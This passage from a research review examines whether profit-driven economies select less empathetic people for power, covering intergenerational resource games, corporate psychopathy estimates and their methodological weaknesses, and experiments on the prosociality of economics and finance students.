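The researchers then changed the rule. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone had to take the median proposal, the third highest of the five. All 20 pools survived for as long as the game lasted. A selfish player would still propose 20, since the present group gains nothing by leaving a full pool, but three restrained players could overrule two selfish ones. The share of players proposing 10 or less also rose from 68 to 88 percent, which Hauser and colleagues attribute to players who are willing to hold back as long as others do. With the original share, the vote would have saved the pool about 81 percent of the time, and the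 higher share raised that to about 99 percent, so most of the improvement came from the rule itself.

Voting reliably preserved the pool only when it bound all five players. When it bound only three, the other two could take what they liked, and most pools failed. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 percent of pools survived 15 groups when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound three players. Paint makers who agreed to treat their waste would face the same problem if two large rivals refused to join.

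Players who took 20 units earned twice as much as those who took 10, but their higher earnings gave them no power over the next group. In an economy where people can use profits to buy more capital, higher earnings might give them that power, which is how critics think the selection works.

In *Intragenerational inequality and intergenerational sustainability*, Nasu, Tawhidul and colleagues (2024) varied the starting sums of 340 Japanese students in a similar game to test how wealth affects restraint. When everyone started with 10 points, they took 12.5 on average, more than the pool could sustain. When two players in each group started with nothing and two with 20 points, the average rose to 14.0. Those who started with nothing took 16.1, and those who started with 20 took 13.0. Players became rich by chance, so the experiment doesn't show what kind of person becomes rich. But the result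 fits Shleifer's view that people behave more ethically when they can afford to.

### Dhaka and the villages of Bogra

The study closest to the critics' claim is *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2016; published in *Sustainability Science* in 2017). It compared Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, with farming villages in the northern district of Bogra. The researchers use "capitalism" to mean the continuing modernisation of competitive societies, and they expected it to make people less willing to make sacrifices for later generations. In each place, they recruited 252 people and divided them into 84 groups of three.

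Six groups played in turn, each in its own room. Each group talked for up to five minutes and then chose A or B. Choosing A paid the group 300 more than choosing B, but lowered the payoffs of both options by 300 for every later group. The table shows one possible sequence, in which four of the six groups choose A, which is about the average in Dhaka.

| Group | A would pay | B would pay | Choice | Group receives |
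|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 900 | A | 1,200 |
| 2 | 900 | 600 | B | 600 |
| 3 | 900 | 600 | A | 900 |
| 4 | 600 | 300 | B | 300 |
| 5 | 600 | 300 | A | 600 |
| 6 | 300 | 0 | A | 300 |

The first group gains 300 by choosing A and costs the five later groups 1,500 in total. The six groups receive 3,900 between them, but would have received 5,400 if all had chosen B. In real money, A paid each member about 60 taka (75 US cents) more than B, roughly a ninth of what an average Bangladeshi household earned in a day. The last group did not know it was last.

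In Dhaka, 59 of the 84 groups (70 percent) chose A, compared with only 17 (20 percent) in the villages. No rival could bankrupt a group for choosing B, so competitive pressure within the game cannot explain this difference. It must come from the values, habits or expectations of one another that the players already had.

To measure generosity, Shahrier and colleagues also had everyone make nine choices about dividing points with an unknown partner. In one, people could take 500 and give the partner 500, take 560 and give 330, or take 500 and give only 100. Players counted as prosocial if they chose the most generous division at least six times, as 20 percent did in Dhaka and 45 percent did in the villages.

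In Dhaka, groups with more prosocial members chose B much more often. Only 4 of the 53 groups with no prosocial member chose it, compared with 5 of the 15 groups with one and all 16 groups with two or three. These counts can be worked out from a follow-up study, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*.

In the original regression, which covered both places, an additional prosocial member raised the chance of choosing B by 59 percentage points. This estimate can apply only near the average, since two more such members cannot raise a probability by 118 points. Living in a village raised the chance by another 30 points. If Dhaka's groups had contained as many prosocial members as the village groups, and each kind of group had behaved as it did in Dhaka, about 60 percent would have chosen B instead of 30 percent. In the villages,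 80 percent chose B, so the mix of people accounts for perhaps three fifths of the gap between Dhaka and the villages.

This is a much stronger link between character and the treatment of later people than the surveys of psychopathic traits found. One reason is that a group decision magnifies individual differences, since two generous people can secure a generous decision despite a less generous third. Another is that both tests measure how readily someone gives up money for a stranger, though neither measures empathy. A third is that the players divided the points after the group game, and some who had just argued for A may have divided them to be consistent with that argument.

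### A minister for the future

In half of the sequences, Shahrier and colleagues picked one member of each group at random to act as a "ministry of future" and speak for later groups. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had found that a similar role made groups of university students more likely to choose B. The role had no visible effect in Dhaka, where 12 of 42 groups chose B in one condition and 13 of 42 in the other. In the villages, 36 groups chose B with a minister and 31 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

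Shahrier and colleagues suggest that the minister's role works only when most people are already prosocial, as about 60 percent of Kamijo's students were. This is plausible, but the students also differed from the people of Dhaka in age, education and nationality. The minister had a say in the group's choice, like the other two members, but she had no obligation to speak for later groups and earned nothing extra for doing so. A company that asks one of its directors to speak for future generations might achieve just as little if she has no duty or incentive to do it.

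### Whether the difference is capitalism

Dhaka and the Bogra villages differ in much more than how capitalist they are. Dhaka has about 10,500 people per square kilometre and the villages have roughly 950 to 1,350, and income, migration and family life differ too. Village farmers are also private producers and live under the same national laws. The study therefore compares city and country more directly than it compares a profit-driven economy with an alternative.

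Shahrier and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the cause of the remaining 30-point gap, but they suspect family ties. In the villages, grandparents, parents and children live close together and pass on farming skills, whereas people in Dhaka work long hours, change occupations and live in smaller families. If this is right, a socialist government that moved farmers into city factories might weaken concern for later generations just as much as private employers do.

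Differences in recruitment may also have widened the gap. In the villages, the researchers drew households at random from local records and invited one earner from each. They had no such records in Dhaka, so they approached workplaces chosen to represent different occupations and recruited through Facebook and personal contacts. Village players may also have expected the later groups to include neighbours or relatives, which was much less likely in a city of 14.5 million people. If so, their restraint partly reflects concern for people they knew.

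Even if the difference in generosity is real, the study's design cannot distinguish whether less generous people move to cities or city life makes people less generous. Suppose a rural population of 100 people includes 35 who are prosocial, and 40 people leave for the city. If 8 of those who leave are prosocial, the city's share will be 20 percent and the villages' share will be 45 percent, as in the study. People who are not prosocial would only have to be about twice as likely to leave (49 percent against 23), without anyone's values changing. But the same figures could arise if everybody were equally likely to move and city life then made people less generous.

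The team favours the explanation that society forms people's attitudes. A companion study by Shahrier, Kotani and Makoto Kakinaka, *Social Value Orientation and Capitalism in Societies* (2016), linked modernisation to a smaller share of prosocial people. To show that modernisation causes the change, researchers would have to test people before they move to a city and again some years later. Studies of market exposure in other societies could also help separate the effects of trade from those of city life.

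The critics' claim is also about who gains control of production, but the Dhaka sample ranged from managers to people living in slums. Even if people in the city are less generous overall, managers there might be no less generous than their employees. Capitalism would then have changed the population without selecting less generous people for power.

### Nepal, and people who change their minds

*Concerns for future generations in societies* (Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues, 2018) describes almost the same game, played by 363 people in Nepal, some from cities such as Kathmandu and others from farming villages. City groups again leaned towards A. The researchers recorded the discussions and had outsiders classify each person's arguments. Many city players supported A throughout, while many others went along with whatever their companions argued.

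A few determined people may therefore have disproportionate influence, and promoting such people could do more harm than one would expect from a small change in a firm's average character. The study by Timilsina and colleagues makes it less likely that the difference in Bangladesh arose by chance. But they also drew villagers from household lists and city players from workplaces, so the same doubts about its cause remain.

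The follow-up in Dhaka suggests that ungenerous people may be open to persuasion. Shahrier and colleagues asked 48 new groups to first imagine being the next group and decide what they would ask the present one to do. The members then returned to their own position and made the real choice. If that choice differed from the request, they decided between the two by secret majority vote. In total, 81 percent of these groups chose B, compared with 31 percent in the ordinary game. Among groups with no prosocial members, 80 percent chose B, compared with 12 percent in the ordinary game.

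In interviews afterwards, 71 percent of the players classed as individualists, who mainly maximise their own payoff, said they had switched from A to B. Among the competitors, who prefer to be further ahead of the other person, 55 percent said the same. If these changes were sincere, the earlier choices came more from not thinking about later people than from a settled indifference to them.

This result calls for caution because Shahrier and colleagues ran this version more than a year after the ordinary game, with different people. Players who have just asked for B may also choose it to avoid looking inconsistent to the others in the room. A smaller study, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), found a much weaker effect when 97 people decided alone. Imagining themselves in the next person's place raised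 the share of B choices from 20 to 39 percent among players who were not prosocial, and from 45 to 56 percent among prosocial players.

The interviews in Dhaka also show that voting is unlikely to protect later people when most voters don't already want to. Before their discussions, 106 of the 144 players had favoured A over B, the option that protects later people. If three of these players were chosen at random and voted without talking, B would win only about 17 percent of the time. A binding vote worked in the game run by Hauser and colleagues because most players wanted to spare the pool. If life in a profit-driven economy makes most people less generous, voting will protect later people less, even if generous and ungenerous people are equally likely to become executives.

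### Willing alone, wary together

*Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, January 2026) offers an explanation that depends much less on character. The players were visitors to science festivals in Montpellier. They drew from a pool of 60 units, which refilled if a generation took no more than 30. In one version, each generation was a single person, who could take all 60. In the other, it was three people, who could take up to 20 each and could not talk. In either version, breaking the limit could earn a player up to €4.50 extra.

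Of the 137 people who decided alone, 97.8 percent left enough for the pool to refill, but only 69.9 percent of the 123 who decided in threes took no more than their share of 10. If three such people decide independently, all of them stay within their share about 34 percent of the time. The pool can refill somewhat more often than that, because 29 percent of the players in threes took less than their share, some of them perhaps to make up for others taking too much.

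Bayle and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next generation's welfare, and *p* is how likely she thinks it is that the others will hold back and the pool will survive. Someone who decides alone spares the pool if *β* is at least 0.5. In a group of three, a player who would have to limit herself to 10 units does so if

10 + 30*βp*/(1 − *βp*) ≥ 20.

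The left side is what she takes now plus the value she places on later generations' shares. The right side is what she gets by taking the maximum. The condition holds when *βp* is at least 0.25, so a woman with *β* = 0.6 spares the pool when she is alone. In a group, with the same concern for the future, she holds back if she puts the chance *p* at 42 percent or more, but takes 20 if she puts it at 30 percent.

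If this is right, replacing a callous chief executive with a caring one may achieve little unless she also trusts her rivals to hold back. An economy could also harm later generations by making people expect selfishness from one another, without making anybody more selfish. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market greatly underestimated how much others cared about the vaccine, and may have been learning to expect selfishness in this way.

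Character would still matter in this model, because choices depend on *β* as well as on trust. Someone with a *β* of 0.1 takes the maximum however much she trusts the others. Her indifference does the most damage where trust is high or where she decides alone, as the head of a monopoly might. Managers who expect their rivals to take the maximum behave the same way whether or not they care about future generations.

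The evidence for the model is weaker than the gap between 98 and 70 percent suggests. Bayle and colleagues did not ask players what they expected others to do. Half of the people who played in threes came from a final event at which nobody played alone, so the comparison is partly between different groups of people. Many players were children, and some adults were reluctant to accept any payment. Of those who decided alone, 62 percent took fewer than 30 units, although the pool would have refilled completely if they had taken 30. They gave up money without helping anyone, which suggests that many misunderstood the game or did not care about the money. Their near-universal restraint is therefore weaker evidence that they cared about the future.

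The study by Shahen and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their players also decided alone, so they had no contemporaries to distrust, yet in the ordinary version they chose A 66 percent of the time. The results may differ because a greedy player in Montpellier left all later generations with nothing, whereas choosing A only made each later person somewhat poorer. Burying toxic sludge is usually more like choosing A, since it damages a town's water without ending life there. Prosocial players in the Shahen study chose B more than twice as often as the others, but even they chose A more often than B.

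## Personality studies of who becomes an executive

Studies that pool earlier research or follow people through their careers suggest that people low in empathy have at most a weak tendency to gain power. These studies are better evidence on that question than the research behind articles reporting that 4, 12 or 21 percent of business leaders are psychopaths. None of those figures comes from a random sample of chief executives. The two higher ones come from a questionnaire on which fearless, self-assured people can score highly without being especially callous.

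### The 4 percent figure

In 2002 the psychologist Robert Hare, who devised the standard checklist for psychopathy, told a police conference: "Not all psychopaths are in prison. Some are in the Boardroom." He was answering a journalist's question off the cuff, and newspapers around the world picked up the remark. In 2010, Babiak, Neumann and Hare published some evidence for his claim in *Corporate Psychopathy: Talking the Walk*.

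Paul Babiak, a consultant, used Hare's psychopathy checklist to assess 203 people whom seven American companies had chosen for management training. They included 21 chief executives, presidents and heads of divisions, and 45 people who managed nobody. The checklist has 20 items, among them superficial charm, habitual lying, lack of remorse, lack of empathy, impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency. A rater interviews the person, studies records and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each item, so the maximum is 40. Researchers usually count a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. Babiak left out two items about criminal history, which did not apply to these people, and scaled up the scores on the rest.

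Eight of the 203 managers (3.9 percent) scored at least 30 on the checklist. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent. About 15 percent of male offenders score this high. To compare the managers with the public, Babiak and colleagues converted the managers' scores to equivalent scores on a shorter version of the checklist. About 3 percent of the managers reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2 percent of a large community sample.

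Yet the average manager scored slightly lower than the average member of the public (2.2 against 2.7 out of 24). Most managers had almost no psychopathic traits and a few had a great many. If companies simply favoured these traits, the whole group should have scored higher. Companies may screen out moderately irresponsible people but miss the few who can charm their way through. It's also possible that Babiak gave extreme scores more readily than the people who rated the public.

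The high scorers made a good impression but worked badly with others. For about two thirds of the participants, the companies had anonymous ratings from colleagues and appraisals by bosses. Psychopathy scores correlated at 0.33 with ratings for communication and at 0.30 with ratings for strategic thinking. They correlated at −0.41 with bosses' appraisals of performance, and at −0.71 with ratings for teamwork. Some companies still listed high scorers as future leaders. During the study, the companies dismissed two people for poor performance, neither of whom had a high score. They put two high scorers on probation, and both took legal action against their employers.

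This supports the argument that large organisations promote impressive talkers. It is much weaker evidence that the pursuit of profit selects for callousness, because the companies' own appraisals suggested that these people did their jobs poorly. A company that paid more attention to results would probably have promoted fewer of them.

The high scorers did not clearly rise further than others either. Psychopathy had almost no correlation with rank (0.02), and the companies were no more likely to regard high scorers as having high potential. Babiak and colleagues list the management posts of seven of the nine people who scored 25 or more, and none of the seven was a chief executive or president. But everybody in the sample had already impressed an employer, so we can't tell from the study how many callous people failed to get that far.

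Babiak did all the scoring himself, which is a serious weakness. He based the scores partly on conversations with each person's bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and the same kinds of people supplied the ratings. Complaints about an unpopular manager could therefore raise his psychopathy score and lower his rating as a team player, which may account for part of the −0.71.

### Where "one in five" came from

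The most popular figure is that 21 percent of 261 professionals in supply-chain management, the work of buying materials and getting them to where a company needs them, had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits. It comes from a survey by Nathan Brooks, Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom, and reached the press through the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, a press release for a congress in September 2016. Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*, an article on a website for buyers, puts the number with such levels at 55 and describes them as managers in industries with large negotiating budgets.

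Neither account mentions a chief executive. But CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* put psychopaths in "the CEO office" in its headline and called the 261 people senior executives, though the finding was about people who negotiate with suppliers.

Brooks and Fritzon also wrote a review article suggesting that as many as one in five executives had such traits, and the journal retracted it in June 2017. Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had paraphrased pages from another student's doctoral thesis, which she was examining at the time, believing they came from Brooks's. The passage reviewed an existing theory. The retraction did not concern the survey data, so it is no reason to reject the 21 percent figure, though there are other reasons to doubt what the figure means.

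The survey seems to have appeared in other publications. In *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy*, Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues (2020) give a range of 4 to 20 percent for business. The 20 percent figure appears to come from a 2016 book chapter, *Problem personalities in the workplace*, by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues. In 2021, Croom, Fritzon and Brooks also published a journal article on two samples of executives, one made up entirely of buyers.

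### The 12 percent figure

Croom wrote in an opinion article, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (2021), that psychopathy was up to 12 times more common among senior managers than in the general population. According to Fritzon, Brooks and Croom's book *Corporate Psychopathy* (2020), the 12 percent figure comes from a master's thesis that Croom submitted to the University of Liverpool in 2017. In it he compared supply executives with other business executives using the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that Fritzon and colleagues had also used.

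The comparison with the general population uses two very different tests. The estimate that one person in 100 is psychopathic comes from Hare, whose checklist relies on a trained rater and a high threshold. In the questionnaire, people describe themselves, and researchers choose how far above the average to set the cut-off. Brooks set it at 1.5 standard deviations in his doctoral research. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 percent of people exceed that cut-off. If Croom used the same one, his executives were less than twice as likely as other people to exceed it.

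Brooks's own results show that a percentage means little without a comparison group. Brooks (2017), in *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations*, gave the questionnaire to 115 members of the public, 60 professionals and business students, and 44 offenders on probation or parole. The public had the largest share above the cut-off and the offenders had the smallest. The groups were small enough for chance to explain these differences, and few people would conclude from them that psychopathy is least common among offenders.

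The table shows these figures alongside those from Howe and colleagues' 2014 study of finance workers in New York, which Brooks and colleagues summarise.

| Study | People tested | Test | Share above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babiak and colleagues | 203 managers and professionals | Checklist, 30 points or more | 3.9% |
| Howe and colleagues | 55 finance workers | Questionnaire, 2 standard deviations | 7.3% |
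| Croom's thesis | Supply and other executives | Questionnaire | 12% |
| Australian Psychological Society | 261 supply-chain professionals | Questionnaire | 21% |
| Brooks | 60 professionals and business students | Questionnaire, 1.5 standard deviations | 11.7% |
| Brooks | 115 members of the public | Questionnaire, 1.5 standard deviations | 18.3% |
| Brooks | 44 offenders | Questionnaire, 1.5 standard deviations | 9.1% |

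*Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships* (Croom, Fritzon and Brooks, 2021) reports a significant relation between psychopathy and seniority, which supports the critics more than any of these percentages does. Babiak and colleagues found no such relation with the checklist. Howe and colleagues found none with the questionnaire, although their sample of 55 people was too small to reveal a weak one. Croom and colleagues tested people only once, so their result could mean that seniority makes people more psychopathic.

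### Bold or callous

The questionnaire's total score combines fearless dominance (close to what other researchers call boldness), self-centred impulsivity and coldheartedness. It matters which of these traits executives have, because Syropoulos and colleagues linked meanness, but not boldness, to less concern for the far future.

Business people seem to stand out mainly for boldness, or fearless dominance. In Brooks's research, the business group scored higher on this trait than the public or the offenders, but the three groups did not differ clearly in coldheartedness. Among Howe's finance workers, seven had very high scores for fearless dominance and five for coldheartedness. Fearless dominance was the only trait that varied with income. It was highest among people earning between $100,000 and $200,000 and lower among those earning more, so boldness may help raise income only up to a point.

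Brooks also found that people with higher psychopathy scores reported less empathy in the public and offender groups, but not in the business group. With only 60 people, he could easily have missed a modest relation. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that even people with a diagnosis of psychopathy do not reliably lack empathy. This may be too sweeping. In a study described by Brooks and colleagues, Decety and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 offenders as they looked at pictures of injuries. The most psychopathic offenders responded normally when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but unusually when they imagined it happening to somebody else. Still, a manager's high score on a psychopathy questionnaire is poor evidence that he feels little for others, because many of the points may come from being hard to frighten.

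### Ninety-two studies together

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled the results of 92 studies. They found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that the relation was weak, according to Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018). Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

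Writing for the psychologists' society SPSP, Landay and Harms add that leaders with psychopathic tendencies were also slightly less effective, and that their employees strongly disliked them. Leaders who are very reckless and nasty do badly, but those with very little of any psychopathic trait may also do worse than those in the middle. Landay and Harms suggest that some boldness helps people make hard decisions when others hesitate. If this pattern holds, a board that chose the most effective candidates would tend to avoid the most psychopathic ones.

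The results differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders. Women with these tendencies were less likely to be rated well as leaders, which was not true of men. Since men hold most of the top jobs in business, selection for these traits could be somewhat stronger in those jobs than the average for both sexes suggests.

Narcissism follows a similar pattern. Grijalva and colleagues concluded in a 2015 meta-analysis that narcissists were more likely to become leaders, and that their extraversion explained why. Narcissists rated themselves as better leaders, but their bosses, colleagues and subordinates did not. Moderately narcissistic leaders did best. Employers may therefore be choosing people who are sociable and assertive, and unintentionally choosing more narcissists as a result.

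More recent work weakens the argument that psychopathic people rise because they are good at business. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes a meta-analysis of 166 samples totalling 49,350 people. Those with stronger psychopathic traits tended to perform worse at their tasks and to do less for their organisations beyond their formal duties. If this also holds for executives, firms that promote such people should do worse than rivals that don't, and competition would weaken the selection for psychopathic traits that critics say it causes.

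A critic can reply that these meta-analyses mostly measure how well other people think someone does a job. Subordinates may give a manager low marks for closing a plant that shareholders wanted closed. An ordinary performance rating also doesn't show whether someone saved money by burying toxic waste. So psychopathic people could be worse employees in general and still have an advantage in the few decisions that matter most to later generations. None of these meta-analyses tests that possibility.

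### What a weak correlation does at the top

A correlation that hardly matters in a typical office can matter more at the top, because very few people get there. Suppose career success and callousness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*. The most successful 1 percent of people average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in success, so they average 2.67*r* standard deviations above the mean in callousness. The table also shows how many of them would be very callous, or at least two standard deviations above the mean.

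| Correlation between callousness and success | Average callousness of the top 1% | Share of the top 1% who are very callous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 7% |

If callousness and success have a correlation of 0.1, and chief executives of large companies come from the most successful 1 percent of people, a country with 1,000 large companies would have about 41 very callous chief executives, instead of the 23 expected with no correlation. If they come from the most successful one in 10,000, the number rises to about 54. So Landay and her colleagues had good reason to urge companies to screen candidates, even though they thought the headlines were overblown.

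The "one in five" claim is extreme. By the same arithmetic, one in five of the top 1 percent would be this callous only if the correlation were nearly 0.5, which is clearly not weak.

Real careers may not follow this pattern. In Babiak's sample, the average score was low but a handful of people scored very high, which a single steady pressure towards callousness would not produce. The pooled studies also cover many people who lead small teams, whereas in the last few promotions before the boardroom, selection for callousness might be stronger, or it might reverse as boards look harder at the few remaining candidates.

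### Following students for fourteen years

In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) studied whether callous people rise, using personality tests taken before people's careers began. American undergraduates and business students had taken the tests as part of their courses, and the researchers contacted them in 2018, about 14 years later on average. The researchers preregistered both studies.

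The tests measured disagreeableness, a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. This is arguably a better measure for the critics' claim than a total psychopathy score, which also counts fearlessness. To measure power, Anderson and colleagues asked how much influence people had over important decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in their organisation. In the second study, 540 co-workers also rated the participants' power and described how they behaved at work.

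Disagreeable students did not end up with noticeably more or less power than agreeable ones. Each standard deviation of disagreeableness was associated with 0.045 standard deviations more power among the 457 people in the first study and 0.020 more among the 214 people in the second. Chance could easily explain both results. Extraversion was associated with about 0.25 standard deviations more power in each study, so the method could detect a trait linked to power.

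The co-workers' descriptions suggest why disagreeableness made so little difference. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, and people who intimidated others tended to have more power. But disagreeable people were also less generous and caring, and generous, caring people tended to have more power too. The researchers estimated that someone one standard deviation more disagreeable than average gained about 0.11 standard deviations of power through aggression and lost about 0.16 through lack of generosity. The gain and the loss cancelled out, within the margin of error.

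A candidate for plant manager might shout in meetings and make colleagues give way, or help colleagues with their problems and gain their support when the post falls vacant. Neither approach wins reliably. Someone who could both frighten opponents and help allies might do better, and extraverts came closest to this. They were more aggressive than other people, but also more generous, more competent and better at making alliances.

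Anderson and colleagues asked participants how harsh, selfish and suspicious their workplaces were, and found no reliable sign that disagreeable people do better in ruthless companies. The estimate in the larger study leaned slightly in that direction, so a small advantage remains possible.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that nasty bosses may have become nasty after gaining power, and cite earlier research in which power encouraged such behaviour. But they also measured personality at the follow-up, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made people lastingly colder, the more powerful participants should have scored higher on disagreeableness by then. Most participants were in their late thirties, so the change may take longer or need more power than they had.

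The studies cannot rule out weak selection. Combining the two estimates gives a correlation of about 0.04, with a margin of error from roughly −0.04 to 0.11. That range includes 0.1, the value at which 4 percent of people at the top would be very callous, but 0.2 is well outside it. Probably few of the participants were chief executives. They had also attended selective universities, and only about a third of the people contacted for the first study took part. The least agreeable may have ignored a request for help, although those who replied had much the same personality scores as those who did not.

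Anderson and colleagues point out that organisations gave disagreeable people power as often as agreeable ones, despite the damage disagreeable people do once they have it. The people in charge were therefore about as callous as everyone else.

### Six chief executives after the scandal

Other researchers have started from known corporate disasters. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes how Stahl and colleagues applied Hare's checklist to six former chief executives: Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat and Thomas Middelhoff of the German retail group Arcandor. Courts have convicted all except Fuld.

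Stahl and colleagues concluded that a chief executive's character and his company influenced each other. Weak ethical safeguards left him freer to act on his darker tendencies, and his conduct then weakened the safeguards further. This seems plausible, and none of the three simple explanations (selection, formation and constraint) accounts for it alone. The same man might have done little harm at a company whose auditors and directors stood up to him.

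The researchers chose these six men because of scandals, so the sample cannot show how common such characters are among chief executives. Estimating that would require similar assessments of executives whose companies stayed honest. The checklist also includes lying, manipulating people, feeling no remorse and refusing to accept responsibility. A rater who knows that a man deceived his shareholders for years will probably give him points for several of these, so a high score may partly describe the fraud instead of explaining it.

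Raters who score psychopathy from case histories can disagree widely, even about serial killers. According to Brooks and colleagues, Stone scored 99 serial sexual murderers from biographies and found that 91 percent reached the threshold of 30 for psychopathy. When Hickey and colleagues had trained raters score five notorious serial killers, only Ted Bundy reached it. Scores for disgraced executives need at least as much caution.

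### What nobody has measured

No one has yet given a good test of callousness to a random sample of chief executives. Babiak and colleagues explain that companies fear embarrassing revelations and let outsiders in only once they trust them. Even with full cooperation, researchers would need about 1,650 executives and as many other people to have an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 4 percent from the ordinary 2.3 percent. Comparing the two groups' average scores would require fewer people, about 215 in each group if the true difference were 0.27 standard deviations.

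Such a study would still not show that business favours callous people more than other routes to power do. Brooks and colleagues cite research that found high levels of psychopathic traits in some American presidents, mayors, senior judges and university deans. Among the presidents, boldness was associated with better ratings for leadership, while meanness and poor restraint were not. But researchers have not given the same test to comparable samples of chief executives, generals, senior civil servants and heads of cooperatives. Without that comparison, even firm evidence that executives are callous would support the critics of capitalism no more than it would support Luke Kemp's view that every hierarchy favours such people.

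None of these personality studies measured executives' concern for future generations either, so any estimate has to combine the results for executives with those for ordinary people. If executives are 0.27 standard deviations meaner than average, as they would be with a correlation of 0.1, their regard for people living a century from now would be only about 0.05 points lower than other people's on Syropoulos and colleagues' scale from 0 to 3.

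## Choice experiments with managers and people entering business

People can describe themselves as kinder than they are on a personality questionnaire, so choice experiments test whether they will give up money to be kind. These experiments suggest that less generous people are somewhat more likely to go into economics and finance. They do not show that such people are more likely to reach top positions, and in one early experiment chief executives behaved better than students.

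### Economics students

Economists usually assume in their models that people act in their own interest. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) argued in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* that learning such models makes students behave more selfishly, which would be a case of formation. The rival explanation is selection, in which selfish people are more likely to enrol.

To separate selection from teaching, researchers need to observe students before lectures can affect them. At the University of Zurich, every student has to decide each semester whether to give money to two social funds. Frey and Meier (2003) followed these decisions over five semesters. According to the psychologist Adam Grant, the data covered more than 28,000 people, and 62 percent of the economics students gave at least once to help students in need, compared with 69 percent of the others. The gap already existed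 when they started their studies, so teaching cannot explain it.

Espín and colleagues found something similar in a classroom survey of more than 500 students. Among both first-year and older students, those studying economics reported being more self-interested and less compassionate than the others. But only the older economics students were more likely than other students their age to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. Studying economics may therefore change what students expect of other people more than what they want for themselves. This could still harm later generations if, as in Bayle and colleagues' model, people who expect others to be greedy stop restraining themselves.

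In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Daniele Girardi describes a study of students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, some of whom were taking intermediate microeconomics. He and his colleagues found that studying economics had no significant effect on the students' preferences or political views.

Business degrees may have more influence. In *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students on a bachelor's programme in business and economics. These students became less prosocial relative to a comparable control group, and the younger ones changed more. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) compared business students with social work students in games about dividing money and taking from a common pool. The business students made more selfish choices, especially in their final term,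 while first-term and final-term social work students hardly differed from each other.

Petersen and colleagues attribute the business students' behaviour to both selection and education. But their first-term and final-term students were different people, and generous students may have dropped out of business before the final term. Sundemo and Löfgren followed the same students over time, so they provide better evidence of education's effect.

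### Who goes into finance

Many economics students never go into business, so it helps to know what jobs they take. In *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (2020), Gill, Heinz and colleagues tested 265 business and economics students in Frankfurt in 2013 and contacted them again more than six years later. By then, 221 of the students they reached had found a permanent job after graduating, 75 of them in finance.

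In 2013 the students played a trust game. The first player receives 8 euros and can send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The second player then decides how much of the tripled sum to return. She can keep it all without penalty, so economists use the share she returns as a measure of trustworthiness. Each student made decisions in both roles. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well they could imagine working in finance.

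| Students | Number | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|
| First job in finance | 75 | 14.8% |
| First job elsewhere | 146 | 22.7% |
| Very keen on finance, first job in finance | 46 | 11.7% |
| Very keen on finance, first job elsewhere | 37 | 20.8% |
| Not keen on finance, first job elsewhere | 52 | 26.4% |

The gap between the first two groups is about half a standard deviation. If we picked one graduate at random from each group, the one in finance would be less trustworthy about 63 percent of the time. Gender, age and scores on a reasoning test explain little of this gap.

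Some students had already done internships in banks by 2013, which might have made them less trustworthy. But when Gill and colleagues left out everyone with experience in finance, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 12. This is good evidence of selection, because working in finance cannot have changed people who had not yet worked there.

Gill and colleagues also conclude that employers do not screen out less trustworthy candidates and may even favour them. The table supports the first claim, since among the students keenest on finance, those who got in had returned only about half as much as those who went elsewhere. It is less certain that employers favour less trustworthy candidates, because many of the more trustworthy students probably looked for work elsewhere without being rejected by a bank. Graduates who started in other industries had sent an average of only 7.5 percent of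 their applications to financial firms, compared with 53.5 percent for those who went into finance.

These results do not apply to business in general. Graduates who went into consulting or auditing were not significantly less trustworthy than those in the remaining industries, though there were only about 27 consultants and 17 auditors. Everyone in the study had chosen to study business or economics, so the comparison shows which industry attracts the less trustworthy of these graduates, but not how the graduates compare with nurses or engineers.

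The future financiers did not seem less patient either. They rated their own patience at 5.2 out of 10, against 5.1 for the others, but they cared more about income. If self-ratings are a fair guide, finance attracts people who are less considerate of a partner but just as willing to wait, much like Veblen's farsighted businessman.

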